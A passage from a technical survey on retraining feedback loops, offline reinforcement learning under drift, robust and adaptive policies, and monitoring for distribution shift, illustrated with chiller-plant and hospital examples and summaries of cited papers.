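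The condition covers only weak influence. A platform that decides which videos people see may affect viewing more than the quality of the videos does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge there too. He assumes that the average outcome is $a f^* + b f$, where $f^*$ is a stable signal such as a video's quality, $f$ is the deployed prediction, and $b$ measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda f^2$ that pulls predictions towards zero. This gives

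$$f_{\text{next}} = \frac{a f^* + b f}{1+\lambda}.$$

Take $a = 1$, $b = 1.5$ and $f^* = 1$, and start with a prediction of 1 minute of watching time:

| Retrainings | Prediction, $\lambda = 0$ | Prediction, $\lambda = 1$ | Actual watching time, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 1.44 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 1.58 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 1.68 | 3.5 |
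| Limit | none | 2 | 4 |

Without the penalty, each prediction raises the watching time, which raises the next prediction, without end. The only self-consistent prediction is $-2$ minutes, which is meaningless, and retraining moves predictions away from it. With $\lambda = 1$, the prediction's distance from its limit shrinks by a quarter at each retraining. Retraining converges as long as $|b| < 1+\lambda$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for a positive influence of any strength.

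The table also shows that the model settles at 2 minutes while people actually watch for 4. Hardt states explicitly that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its level. A video of half the quality would settle at 1 minute, so the ranking is correct, which may be enough for a platform that only ranks videos. A safety limit, however, applies to the level. If the quantity were the hours per month that a server room spends too warm, with a limit of 3, the model would predict 2 when the true figure was 4. The operators could not fix this by deploying 4, because the recursion would then give an actual outcome of 7.

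Even the ranking can be wrong if the influence is stronger for some items than for others. Hardt allows the influence $b$ to vary between items, so each item settles at its own signal divided by $1 + \lambda - b$. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and an influence of 1.5, and a better one has a signal of 1.2 and an influence of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, they settle at 2 and 0.8, so the worse video ranks first.

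Convergence can also be slow. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on how a platform ranks items and 10% on their quality. Each retraining then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 44 retrainings to remove 99% of the initial error. At one retraining a month, that is more than three and a half years, and the quality of the items would have to stay the same throughout.

If the world also drifts for outside reasons, operators may find it hard to separate that drift from the system's own effect. In the unpenalised column of the table, the first two increases are 1.5 and 2.25, so dividing the second by the first gives exactly $b = 1.5$. But if the quality signal rises from 1 to 1.2 before the second retraining, the same division gives 1.63. Hardt shows that this calculation cannot isolate $b$ without further assumptions when signals and influences change.

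### Stable but unsafe

Hardt assumes that deployment preserves the support of the features. For example, a platform may show some kinds of video far more often than others, but it must keep showing every kind. If it stops showing one, the new data contain no watching times for it, and retraining cannot correct a mistaken low prediction.

Learning a policy requires data that cover actions as well as features. In the ECMO example, patients with stem-cell transplants keep arriving, so the features keep their support. But the hospital no longer treats any of them with ECMO, so that state-action pair disappears from the new records. Pessimism then makes the exclusion permanent. Without recent records of the treatment, the learner rates it poorly, so the hospital does not use it and no new records appear. Keeping the older records would preserve some evidence, but about an older version of the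 treatment.

The retrained ECMO model also shows that a stable model can be harmful. It predicts that no such patient will survive, the hospital withholds the treatment, and no patient survives. Because the prediction matches the outcome, further retraining doesn't change the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using such a model never contradict it. An organisation can check whether its model is stable using only the data it has. To check whether another model would do better, it needs to know what data would result from using that model instead, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain.

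Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) conclude in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that repeated retraining is an inadequate answer to this kind of drift. They show that a stable model can perform much worse on the data its own deployment produces than the best available model does on its data. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that all stable and optimal models lie close together when the data's sensitivity to the model is small and the loss is strongly convex. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how strongly deployed models influence their data in practice. Even when a model is close to the optimum, this helps safety only if the loss includes the harm.

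### Mixtures of models and optimal policies

The sepsis example has no stable model because no prediction matches the risk that results from it. A prediction above 30% leads to treatment and a risk of 20%, while a prediction of 30% or less leads to no treatment and a risk of 40%. Retraining on the latest data therefore alternates between 20% and 40% forever. Farina and Perdomo discuss an example of the same form. They also cite a 2026 proof that, when the model's influence is strong, finding a single stable model can be as hard as computing an equilibrium of a general game, which has no known efficient method.

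Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. The models come from an online algorithm, which updates its model after each new observation. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the single model that was best in hindsight on the same data. Many standard algorithms keep the average regret close to zero even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data point. A population that reacts to predictions is no harder to handle than such an opponent. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an organisation picks at random among the first $T$ models, then on average no single model would have done better on the resulting data by more than the average regret, $\text{Regret}_T/T$.

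This holds however people react, even if their behavior changes suddenly. For gradient descent, a standard algorithm that adjusts the model a little at each step, the allowance after $T$ models is $1.5/\sqrt{T}$ if the slope of the loss and the range of models are both at most 1. The allowance is therefore 0.15 after 100 models and 0.015 after 10,000. A controller that updates every five minutes reaches 10,000 models in about five weeks, but a hospital that retrains yearly would need 10,000 years.

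In the sepsis example, a model trained on all past data settles near 30%, the average of the two risks. Its predictions move back and forth across the treatment cutoff, so about half of the patients get treatment and the average risk is 30%, as predicted. Retraining then changes little, even though treating every patient would lower the risk to 20%. Farina and Perdomo's theorem guarantees that predictions fit the data they help to create, but it does not limit how many patients come to harm.

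*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm proven to find the optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The algorithm compares the total reward of slightly different policies, each in the world that policy creates, and moves in the direction that improves the reward. It could therefore find the mixture of pumps that retraining misses. In the paper's experiments, it found better policies than repeated retraining did.

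An operator without an accurate simulator can only get these comparisons by running the trial policies on the real system and waiting for people to react, which offline learning is meant to avoid. The proof also holds only if the world responds very weakly. For ten states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, their formula requires a transition sensitivity below about 0.00000002, even if the policy visits all ten states equally often. The algorithm may still work at sensitivities well above this limit, which is only a condition for the proof.

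Another of Chen and Huang's assumptions conflicts with the support-based safety argument. They require every policy to spend at least a fixed share of its time in every state, so that the learner always has information about each one. If the model includes an unsafe state, such as a tripped compressor, every policy must spend part of its time there. An engineer can satisfy the assumption by leaving unsafe states out of the model, but then the algorithm cannot represent the danger the operators want to avoid.

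## Can a guarantee be designed in advance to survive change?

Suppose a chiller plant's log ends at midnight tonight, and consider two cases in which the plant behaves identically until then. In the first, it continues to behave as it always has. In the second, from tomorrow the compressor trips whenever the condenser pump runs at 60% speed on a warm afternoon. Any log the operators could have tonight is as likely in one case as in the other, so a method that uses only the log must treat the two cases alike.

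This limits what any method can promise. Imagine a method that reads the log and either certifies that 60% speed will be safe tomorrow or withholds the certificate. Its users want a false certificate no more than 5% of the time, whichever future they are in. In the second future every certificate is false, so the method can issue one at most 5% of the time. The logs have the same distribution in the first future, so

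$$\Pr\nolimits_{1}(\text{certificate}) = \Pr\nolimits_{2}(\text{certificate}) \le 0.05,$$

and the method must almost always withhold a certificate that would have been true. A longer log or a better algorithm doesn't help, because the argument does not depend on either. The only way out is to assume that the second future will not happen.

Designers have made different assumptions about how the world will change. Forecasting methods assume that change follows a pattern visible in past data. Worst-case methods assume that the new world stays within a set distance of the old one. Adaptive policies assume that the present world resembles one they were trained on.

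### Forecasting a policy's performance

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, first consider the assumption that transition probabilities change only a little from one episode to the next. An episode might be one day of a patient's treatment. Let $\epsilon$ limit the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities for each state-action pair, and let rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 without changing over time. A policy's expected total reward can then change by at most

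$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

per episode. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$ this is 9.9. The total reward can only lie between $-100$ and 100, so after 20 episodes the bound allows almost any result. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the change is as large as the bound permits, so better analysis cannot rescue this assumption.

They therefore make an assumption about performance itself. For every policy, they assume that expected performance follows a smooth curve over time, such as a sum of a few sine and cosine waves, with independent noise around it. Their method, SPIN, starts from an existing policy that its users trust and works as follows:

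1. It divides the past episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. For a candidate policy, it estimates how well that policy would have done in each past episode. It does this by giving more weight to records of actions that the candidate would have chosen more often than the policy that was running.
3. It fits the curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode.
4. It measures the forecast's uncertainty by keeping the fitted curve, flipping the signs of the errors around it at random, and fitting again. Repeating this many times gives a range of forecasts.
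5. Using the training set, it looks for the candidate whose forecast has the highest lower limit.
6. Using the test set, it compares that candidate with the trusted policy. It switches only if the candidate's lower limit is above the trusted policy's upper limit.
7. It collects more data with whichever policy is now in charge and starts again.

Suppose a candidate policy's estimated performance fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over the past year, while the trusted policy's stayed at 0.6. The candidate's average of 0.7 is higher, so a method that assumes the world doesn't change could adopt it. SPIN would forecast a value below 0.5 and keep the trusted policy.

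If $J_{k+\delta}(\pi)$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ in an episode $\delta$ episodes after the last recorded one, SPIN aims for

$$\Pr\big(J_{k+\delta}(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J_{k+\delta}(\pi_{\text{trusted}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate. "Safe" here means no worse than the trusted policy in the same future episode. If drift makes the trusted policy dangerous, a new policy can meet this condition and be just as dangerous.

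Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a synthetic recommender system with seasonal tastes, allowing a 5% failure rate. They compared it with a similar method that assumes a fixed world and with a version that forecasts but skips the safety test. The failure rate is the percentage of cases in which a method ran a policy worse than the trusted one.

| Speed of change | Failures: fixed world assumed | Failures: SPIN | Failures: forecast, no test | Improvement: fixed world assumed | Improvement: SPIN |
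|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The fixed-world method failed most often at the slowest non-zero speed. Faster change made its estimates noisier, so they less often gave enough confidence to replace the trusted policy. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow change can be more deceptive than fast change. The table also shows that protecting against change reduced the gains when nothing changed, with SPIN gaining about a quarter less than the fixed-world method.

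Their other test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the patient's sensitivity to insulin drifts. Performance in the simulator may not follow the assumed curve exactly, but SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%. The fixed-world method gained about as much on average, but it more often failed by choosing a policy worse than the doctor's initial prescription, and these failures offset the gains from its better choices.

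SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the two higher speeds in the recommender test. The theorem behind its uncertainty ranges guarantees the right failure rate only as the number of episodes grows without limit. SPIN also reuses test data, which the theory does not strictly allow. The method does not cover sudden jumps or drift caused by its own actions. It also requires that the past policies gave every action some minimum probability in every state, a condition that a chiller log produced by fixed rules would fail.

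The assumption that performance changes smoothly is hard to check in advance. An engineer may know that a motor wears gradually but not whether every policy's performance will follow a simple curve as it does. In a blog post of the same title, Chandak lists the link between smooth performance and changes in the underlying dynamics as an open question.

### Forecasting when actions cause the drift

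A policy that wears out a robot's motors affects how well it will perform later. In the toy example of a robot that can walk or run, data logged mostly while walking show a slow decline in performance. Extending that trend would overestimate the future performance of a policy that mostly runs, because running wears the motors faster.

In later work, Chandak and colleagues replace the fixed curve with a rule for how performance changes from one episode to the next, depending on which policy runs. Their method, OPEN, uses the log to estimate how well the new policy would have done in each past episode. It also estimates how well the new policy would have done in the following episode if it had run in both and so had caused the wear in the first. It then fits a rule that predicts each episode's performance from the previous one, and applies the rule repeatedly to forecast later episodes.

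An ordinary fit would get this rule wrong because the estimates of past performance are noisy, and noise in the quantity used for prediction makes a fitted slope too small. Suppose each day's true performance is 0.99 times the previous day's. If the noise is as large as the performance, the fitted slope is about 0.5, and the forecast roughly halves every day. OPEN reduces this error with an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. It first predicts each estimate from the one before it, which is uncorrelated with the new estimate's noise, and then fits the rule to these predictions.

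In the toy example, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once the running policy took over. Chandak and colleagues also tested it on a simulated car whose engine weakens with hard driving, on the diabetes simulator, and on air ambulances that slow down with use while demand varies. OPEN often predicted more accurately than methods that ignored drift or assumed it all came from outside causes, but its errors sometimes grew large when change was fast. One reason is that it weights whole sequences of actions, which can take far more data than weighting single state-action pairs, and each sequence spans two episodes.

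The forecast also relies on past performance containing enough information about future performance. A compressor with a cracked bearing may cool as well as a new one until it fails, and OPEN could not then predict different futures for the two machines. OPEN also evaluates a given policy and has no safety test like SPIN's.

### Forecasting from the calendar

A curve fitted to time can miss simpler patterns. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) predict a policy's value on a future date mainly from past records that share a feature with that date, such as the day of the week or the season. To evaluate a music recommender for next Saturday, their method gives records from other days no weight and, if a seventh of the records come from Saturdays, counts each of those seven times. A separate model, fitted to all the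 records, estimates what else has changed between past Saturdays and the next one.

The method's remaining error is provably the average difference between the true change and the change its model predicts. Suppose users clicked on 10% of recommendations on past December Saturdays and will click on 14% next December. If the model predicts a rise of three percentage points, the method's estimate is 13%, which is one point too low. If behaviour on matching dates stays the same, no correction is needed. But the model learns only from the past, so the method will not correct for an unprecedented change in taste.

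A finer feature makes the matching dates more alike but leaves fewer of them, just as dividing a log by season does. Shimizu and colleagues report that their method clearly beat earlier ones on synthetic and real recommendation data, including a forecasting method that SPIN builds on. However, their theory covers only single-step decisions, such as which song to recommend now. A plant controller would also need a theory that covers how today's choice affects the states that follow.

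### Forecasting hidden wear

In the work just described, the date is known. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Datasets with Structured Non-Stationarity* (Ackermann, Osa and Sugiyama, 2024), by contrast, considers logs that contain gradual change nobody recorded. For example, a robot's joints may wear over months while each task lasts only a minute. The paper assumes that a hidden condition stays fixed during each episode and changes between episodes in a partly predictable way.

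Their method learns to recognise the hidden condition through a matching task. Given a few episodes from one robot, a neural network must pick out a later episode of the same robot from a set that includes other robots' episodes. To do this well, the network must represent what distinguishes one condition from another. The method adds this representation to every recorded state and trains the policy on the result. A second network predicts the next episode's condition from the previous ones, so that the policy can adjust in advance.

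In a simulated task with varying wind, this raised the average reward from 18.9, for a policy that ignored the hidden condition, to 23.6. On a realistic model of a four-legged robot carrying different weights, it rose from 17.2 to 18.1, while a policy that knew the condition exactly earned 18.7. For another simulated robot whose leg length changed, the average rose by 17%, but the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlapped.

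Misidentifying the current condition can hurt a policy's performance. In a task with a moving goal, Ackermann and colleagues gave a policy the correct condition 84% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and its performance dropped significantly. When they made the sequence of conditions less predictable, their forecast-based method fell behind one that inferred the condition during the episode.

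### Forecasting sensor errors

Sensor drift allows a more specific assumption because the plant itself may still follow its old transition probabilities. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) train a policy on accurate readings and then add an unknown offset to each affected sensor. The offset stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes, following real-world time series.

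Their system, FORL, combines two kinds of evidence. A general forecasting model predicts the next offsets from past ones. The operators learn those past offsets only after a delay, as they would from periodic calibration. A second model uses the changes in the readings after each action, which a constant offset doesn't affect. If a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, however wrong its position sensor is. Several places may fit this description, so FORL compares them with the forecasts and, for each coordinate, uses the forecast that best matches one of them.

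The table gives scores averaged over five series of offsets, where 100 is expert performance. The third method passes the forecast to a technique designed for noisy readings.

| Simulated task | No correction | Forecast alone | Forecast and noise removal | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
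| Kitchen tasks | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

A forecast can also make performance worse. On one series of offsets in the large maze, the score was 16.2 without correction and 2.4 with the forecast alone. FORL scored 42.9 on the same series because it checked the forecast against the robot's movements.

The check depends on the plant behaving as it did in training. Suppose a chiller's temperature sensor reads low and its condenser is also fouled. The same action then cools the water more slowly than it did in the log. A system like FORL would search for a state in which a clean chiller cools at that rate, and could infer the wrong temperature.

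### Assuming a limit on change

Designers who distrust forecasts can prepare for every change up to a certain size. For each state-action pair, they start from the estimated probabilities $\hat P$ and define an uncertainty set:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\rho}(s,a) = \Big\{P : \mathrm{TV}\big(P,\, \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \rho \Big\}.$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, and the number $\rho$ is the radius of the set. The learner then values each action by the worst member of its set:

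$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{\rho}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

With this measure of distance, in the worst member of the set, a probability of up to $\rho$ moves from the best next states to the worst one. If the true probabilities stay inside the sets, the policy earns at least the calculated value. Unlike a forecast, this guarantee does not require the probabilities to change smoothly, so they may jump anywhere within the sets.

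A larger radius gives more protection but lowers performance. Suppose a plant can meet its load with one chiller, saving 10 units of money a day, or with two, saving 6. A trip costs 100 units when one chiller is running, but 20 when a second can carry part of the load. In the log, each arrangement has a 1% chance of a trip per day. The worst case within radius $\rho$ raises that chance to $0.01 + \rho$.

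| Radius | Guaranteed daily result: one chiller | Guaranteed daily result: two chillers | Choice | Average result if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 5.8 | One | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 5.4 | One | 9.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 4.8 | Two | 5.8 |
| 0.10 | −1.0 | 3.8 | Two | 5.8 |

The choice switches at a radius of 0.04. An operator who sets a radius of 0.05 and sees no change gives up 3.2 units a day, more than a third of the possible saving. With a radius of 0.02, the guarantee is a saving of 7 units a day, but the operator loses an average of 1 unit a day if the chance of a trip rises by 0.10.

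The guarantee weakens quickly over many steps, for the same reason as in the coupling bound. If a plant earns 1 unit per step until it fails, and the log contains no failures, a radius of 0.01 roughly halves the guaranteed value when $\gamma = 0.99$. The standard calculation also finds the worst probabilities for each state-action pair separately, although a real fault such as a fouled condenser affects many pairs in related ways. The guaranteed value can therefore be far lower than the value under any physically possible fault.

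Old data can determine the radius needed to cover sampling error but not drift, because the data were collected before the change. With unlimited records from last year, the intervals used by the shield described earlier would shrink to single points, so they would not allow for any change this year.

Operators who use the largest past year-to-year change as the radius are forecasting that future changes will be no larger, and even the past change can be hard to measure. Suppose the chance of a trip for one state-action pair rises from 1% to 1.1%. To measure that rise with a standard error of half its size, operators would need about 80,000 records of the pair from each year. A log with one record every five minutes has only about 105,000 records a year for all pairs together.

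The distance measure also determines which changes count as possible. A set based on total variation, unlike one based on relative entropy, can include new outcomes, but only those the designer has listed as states in the model.

Ada and colleagues provide some evidence about what happens when the radius is exceeded, though they tested changes in sensor readings, not in transition probabilities. One of their policies was trained with RORL, an algorithm for making policies robust to small errors in the observed state. In the large maze with sensor offsets, this policy scored 2.8 on its own, no better than an ordinary policy, which scored 3.5. When FORL corrected most of each offset, the robust policy scored 71.9 and the ordinary one 38.8. This is probably because the full offsets were much larger than the errors RORL trains for, while the errors left after correction were small enough.

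### Adapting after deployment

If a policy can learn during operation, its designer has to make sure that it can recognise new conditions and respond to them, but does not have to predict the change.

Even without drift, a log rarely covers everything, so many possible worlds fit it equally well. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a room that has four doors, one of them unlocked. A picture indicates which one, but the policy has learned from a limited set of pictures and sometimes misreads a new one. If a fixed policy picks the wrong door, its state doesn't change, so it keeps trying that door, whereas an adaptive policy tries another. Making the fixed policy more pessimistic would not help, because it still could not use the fact that the door did not open.

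Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy with the best average result over the possible worlds generally has to use its recent history, and that the best fixed policy can be far worse. Their practical method trains several value estimates, one for each possible world, and gives them equal weight at the start. After each step, an estimate loses more weight the larger its squared prediction error, and the policy favours actions with high values under the estimates that still carry weight. Suppose there are two estimates, one exactly right and the other with a squared error of 1 at each step. Their weights are 73% and 27% after one step, and 95% and 5% after three.

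After training on 200 mazes, the adaptive policy solved 31% of new mazes, compared with 23% for a pessimistic one. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, a difference within the uncertainty of the results. On standard simulated robots, the gains were mostly small, and on one dataset the adaptive policy scored lower than the pessimistic method it was based on (98.5 against 101.8). Ghosh and colleagues explain that adapting helps only if the data leave several distinct possibilities open.

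That condition is a problem when the world drifts. A long log leaves the learner with little doubt about the recorded actions, even though their results may have changed since. Suppose a pump setting has 10,000 records and no trips, and a learner compares a world where it trips once in 10,000 uses with one where it trips once in 100. The log favours the safer world by a factor of about $10^{43}$. Each new trip favours the other world by a factor of only 100, so the learner would need more than 20 trips to consider the two equally likely. The remedy is for the learner to consider worlds that can change after the log ends, as Ackermann and colleagues do with their hidden condition. The designer must then decide which changes are possible and how likely they are.

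Other methods learn from many different worlds in advance. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a model that predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in training:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

During operation, the system keeps the functions $g_i$ fixed and adjusts only the weights $b_i$ to fit recent transitions. The policy takes these weights as extra inputs, so its choices can change without retraining. If one function described a clean condenser and another a fouled one, equal weights could describe a half-fouled condenser. But if a valve sticks and no combination of the functions describes a stuck valve, even the best weights will give wrong predictions.

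Such training needs data from different conditions. *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics* (2024) uses 200,000 transitions for most of its training conditions. Test conditions change every 50 steps and come from the training range and a band extending 20% beyond it. The policy identifies the current conditions from its last eight steps, so about a seventh of the time, some of those steps are from before the latest change. A company that runs thousands of buildings might be able to collect comparable data, but the owner of one chiller plant has data only from the conditions that plant has been through.

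### Does adapting mean leaving the support?

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, question whether pessimism should be the main aim of offline learning. For policies that will keep learning after deployment, they want offline training to preserve the ability to remember recent events, try uncertain actions and correct mistakes. They take an action's absence from the log to mean that its value is unknown, not that it is bad. If training gives such an action almost no chance of being chosen, the policy may never discover that it works.

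Drift strengthens their case. In the earlier example of a fouled condenser, the recorded pump speed of 60% now trips the compressor, and 80% might prevent the trip. A policy confined to the support of the data can't try 80%, so it will keep running the pump at 60%, which has become dangerous.

The argument for staying in the support is that the log provides no evidence that 80% is safe either. The log fits a world where the higher speed prevents the trip and one where it burns out the pump motor. The policy would have to try that speed, and risk the motor, to reveal which world is real. Trying a locked door takes only a few seconds, but a wrong dose of insulin can injure a patient before anyone can correct it. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism suits high-stakes uses and also prevents a technical failure, overestimating untried actions. They expect that failure to return when designers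 relax pessimism, and accept that some pessimism may still be necessary.

They also argue that adaptation and safety are compatible, since an adaptive policy can be averse to risk. How far this is true depends on how the designer expresses safety. Under the Bayesian approach they favour, the policy tries an uncertain action when the expected benefit of learning about it exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of causing damage worth 1,000 units and otherwise saves 1 unit a day. The expected saving exceeds the expected damage if the plant can use the new setting for at least 53 days. But if the operators allow at most a 1% chance of damage, they cannot run the trial, however much it would save.

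A policy can adapt to some changes while taking only actions recorded in the data. If the operators sometimes ran the pump at 80% on warm afternoons, a policy could switch to that speed after detecting that the pressure rises faster than it used to, though the old records would no longer prove that speed safe. Ackermann and colleagues went further and weakened the penalty for departing from the logged behaviour, because different hidden conditions called for larger departures than usual. Ni and colleagues list guarantees for such policies under changed conditions as an open problem.

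The two aims therefore conflict more often when the log is less varied. A log with several actions for each state gives an adaptive policy alternatives to switch to. Fixed rules, like those that ran the two chiller plants before the 2021 trial, produce a log with roughly one action per state, so any adaptation means trying something the log does not contain.

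## Which changes can monitoring see, and which does it miss?

Neither an adaptive policy nor a human operator can respond to a change until something reveals it. In a chiller plant, four kinds of evidence can do so: the distance between current states and the states in the log, the error of a model that predicts the next state, recorded outcomes such as limit breaches, and the agreement between sensors. The table compares how well each reveals the three failures described earlier: familiar actions with new results, states missing from the log, and sensor readings that have changed their meaning.

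| Signal | New results of familiar actions | States missing from the log | Changed sensors | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the dataset | Only once they lead to new states | Yes | Only if readings leave the recorded range | None for a new state | Little computation, but many alarms about harmless novelty |
| Next-state prediction error | Yes, for actions the policy takes | Often, though the model is unreliable there | Jumps, but hardly any slow drift | A few steps for a large change, many for a small one | A model of the plant as it was when logged |
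| Outcomes and breaches | Yes, if they cause harm | Yes, if they cause harm | Only if someone measures the outcome independently | Until after the harm, sometimes by months | The harm itself, and the work of recording it |
| Cross-checks between sensors | No | No | Yes, unless the sensors drift together | A few readings for a jump, longer for slow drift | Extra sensors and their upkeep |

### Why a support check misses a fouled condenser

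Suppose that on warm afternoons, running the pump at 60% speed for five minutes used to bring the refrigerant pressure to 9.0 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. Scale in the condenser raises this to 9.4 bar. The log also contains pressures of up to 10 bar in the same weather, recorded when the operators had just run the pump more slowly. The starting state, the action and the new pressure therefore all pass a support check, which doesn't use the transition probabilities that link them. A model trained on the log predicts 9.0 bar, so its error is 0.4 bar, or four standard deviations.

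The order of the states can also reveal such a change. In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) write each run as a string of states and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a recent string into an old one. If the plant used to go from "warm" to "normal" in one step and now takes two, the strings differ by one insertion, even though every state is familiar. In simulations with artificial drift, these counts distinguished changed worlds from unchanged ones. But hotter weather or a new policy also changes the strings, so a fair comparison needs the same policy and similar conditions.

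Prediction error is much less useful for detecting a slowly drifting sensor. Suppose the water temperature follows $T_{\text{next}} = 0.9\,T + c$, where $c$ depends on the action, and the sensor reads 1.5°F low. The model starts from that low reading, so its prediction is $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$°F too low. The next reading is again 1.5°F too low, so it differs from the prediction by only 0.15°F.

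Comparing two sensors in the same water would show the full 1.5°F difference but, as in the chiller trial, not which sensor was wrong. A third sensor can identify the wrong one by majority, unless two probes from the same batch have aged alike. Engineers can also check a sensor against physics, since the heat a chiller removes must match the flow and temperature drop of the water. None of these checks would detect a fouled condenser if the sensors were accurate.

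### Testing a log for change before deployment

A log that covers months or years may already contain a change. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test that looks for one without collecting new data. It compares estimates of each action's value, $Q(s,a)$. For each candidate date $u$, it estimates $Q$ once from the records before $u$ and once from the records after it. For a log that runs from $T_0$ to $T$, one version of the test statistic is

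$$\max_{u}\; \frac{\sqrt{(u-T_0)(T-u)}}{T-T_0}\;\cdot\; \operatorname*{average}_{(s,a)\text{ in the log}} \Big|\hat Q_{\text{before }u}(s,a) - \hat Q_{\text{after }u}(s,a)\Big|.$$

The fraction is 0.5 for a date in the middle of the log and 0.3 for a date a tenth of the way in, so comparisons with few records on one side get less weight. To judge whether the maximum is unusually large, the method simulates the values it could take if $Q$ had never changed, by multiplying the errors left over from the fit by random numbers. The simulation study repeats this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the actual maximum.

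Because the best policy depends only on $Q$, the test does not respond to changes in the mix of states or in the operators' habits. A cool summer, for example, should not trigger it. To choose training data, Li and colleagues apply the test to longer and longer recent stretches of the log and keep the longest one they reach before it detects a change.

They applied this to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which a phone app encouraged newly qualified American doctors to be more active. Each week the app sent an activity message with a probability of one in four. People can tire of such messages, so one that helps in the first month may annoy them by the fifth. They trained the learner on the first 22 weeks of data, using step count as the reward, and evaluated the resulting policies on the last four weeks.

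| Specialty | Doctors | Data the test selected | Estimated daily steps compared with using all 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Last 6 weeks | 129 to 168 more |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Last 5 weeks | 42 to 112 fewer |
| Family practice | 125 | All 22 weeks | No difference |

The ranges come from using two discount factors. The gain in emergency medicine is about 2%, estimated from records rather than by running the policy. In paediatrics, the p-values suggested two changes, and behaviour after the second resembled behaviour before the first. Discarding the older records therefore lost useful data, which is the usual risk under recurring drift.

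The test can miss recent changes because it skips candidate dates near the ends of the record, a tenth at each end in the simulations. Run on a whole three-year log, it would miss a compressor fault from the last three and a half months. Testing a shorter recent stretch narrows that gap but leaves less data. Also, $Q$ measures only what the reward measures. If the reward is saved electricity, a change that brings the compressor closer to tripping may leave $Q$ unchanged. Rewarding the absence of breaches would not help, because a log that contains only safe states has no breaches to compare. A better reward would be the remaining margin below the pressure limit, which can shrink before a breach occurs.

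### Harmless and harmful change

A detected change may not matter. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a shift in a model's inputs does not show how its accuracy changes. The same shift can also have different causes. If the average age in a hospital's records jumps from 55 to 62, the patients may be older, or new software may be filling in missing ages with 99. A model might be accurate for older patients but inaccurate when the recorded ages are false.

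The method reproduces the observed changes on a baseline dataset with known outcomes, treating population changes separately from faults in the data pipeline. It then estimates the model's current accuracy and how much accuracy a repair would restore. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved both estimates. However, because the outcomes come from the baseline, the estimates would not reflect a change in outcomes among patients with the same true features.

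*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful once the model's average loss since deployment exceeds its original loss by more than a chosen tolerance. This excludes changes that leave the model accurate, but a long good record delays the point at which a drop in accuracy counts as harmful. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and 15% from then on, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The average since deployment passes 10% only after another 1,000 steps. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that is about three and a half days, even if it could measure its errors perfectly.

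### Estimating errors without true outcomes

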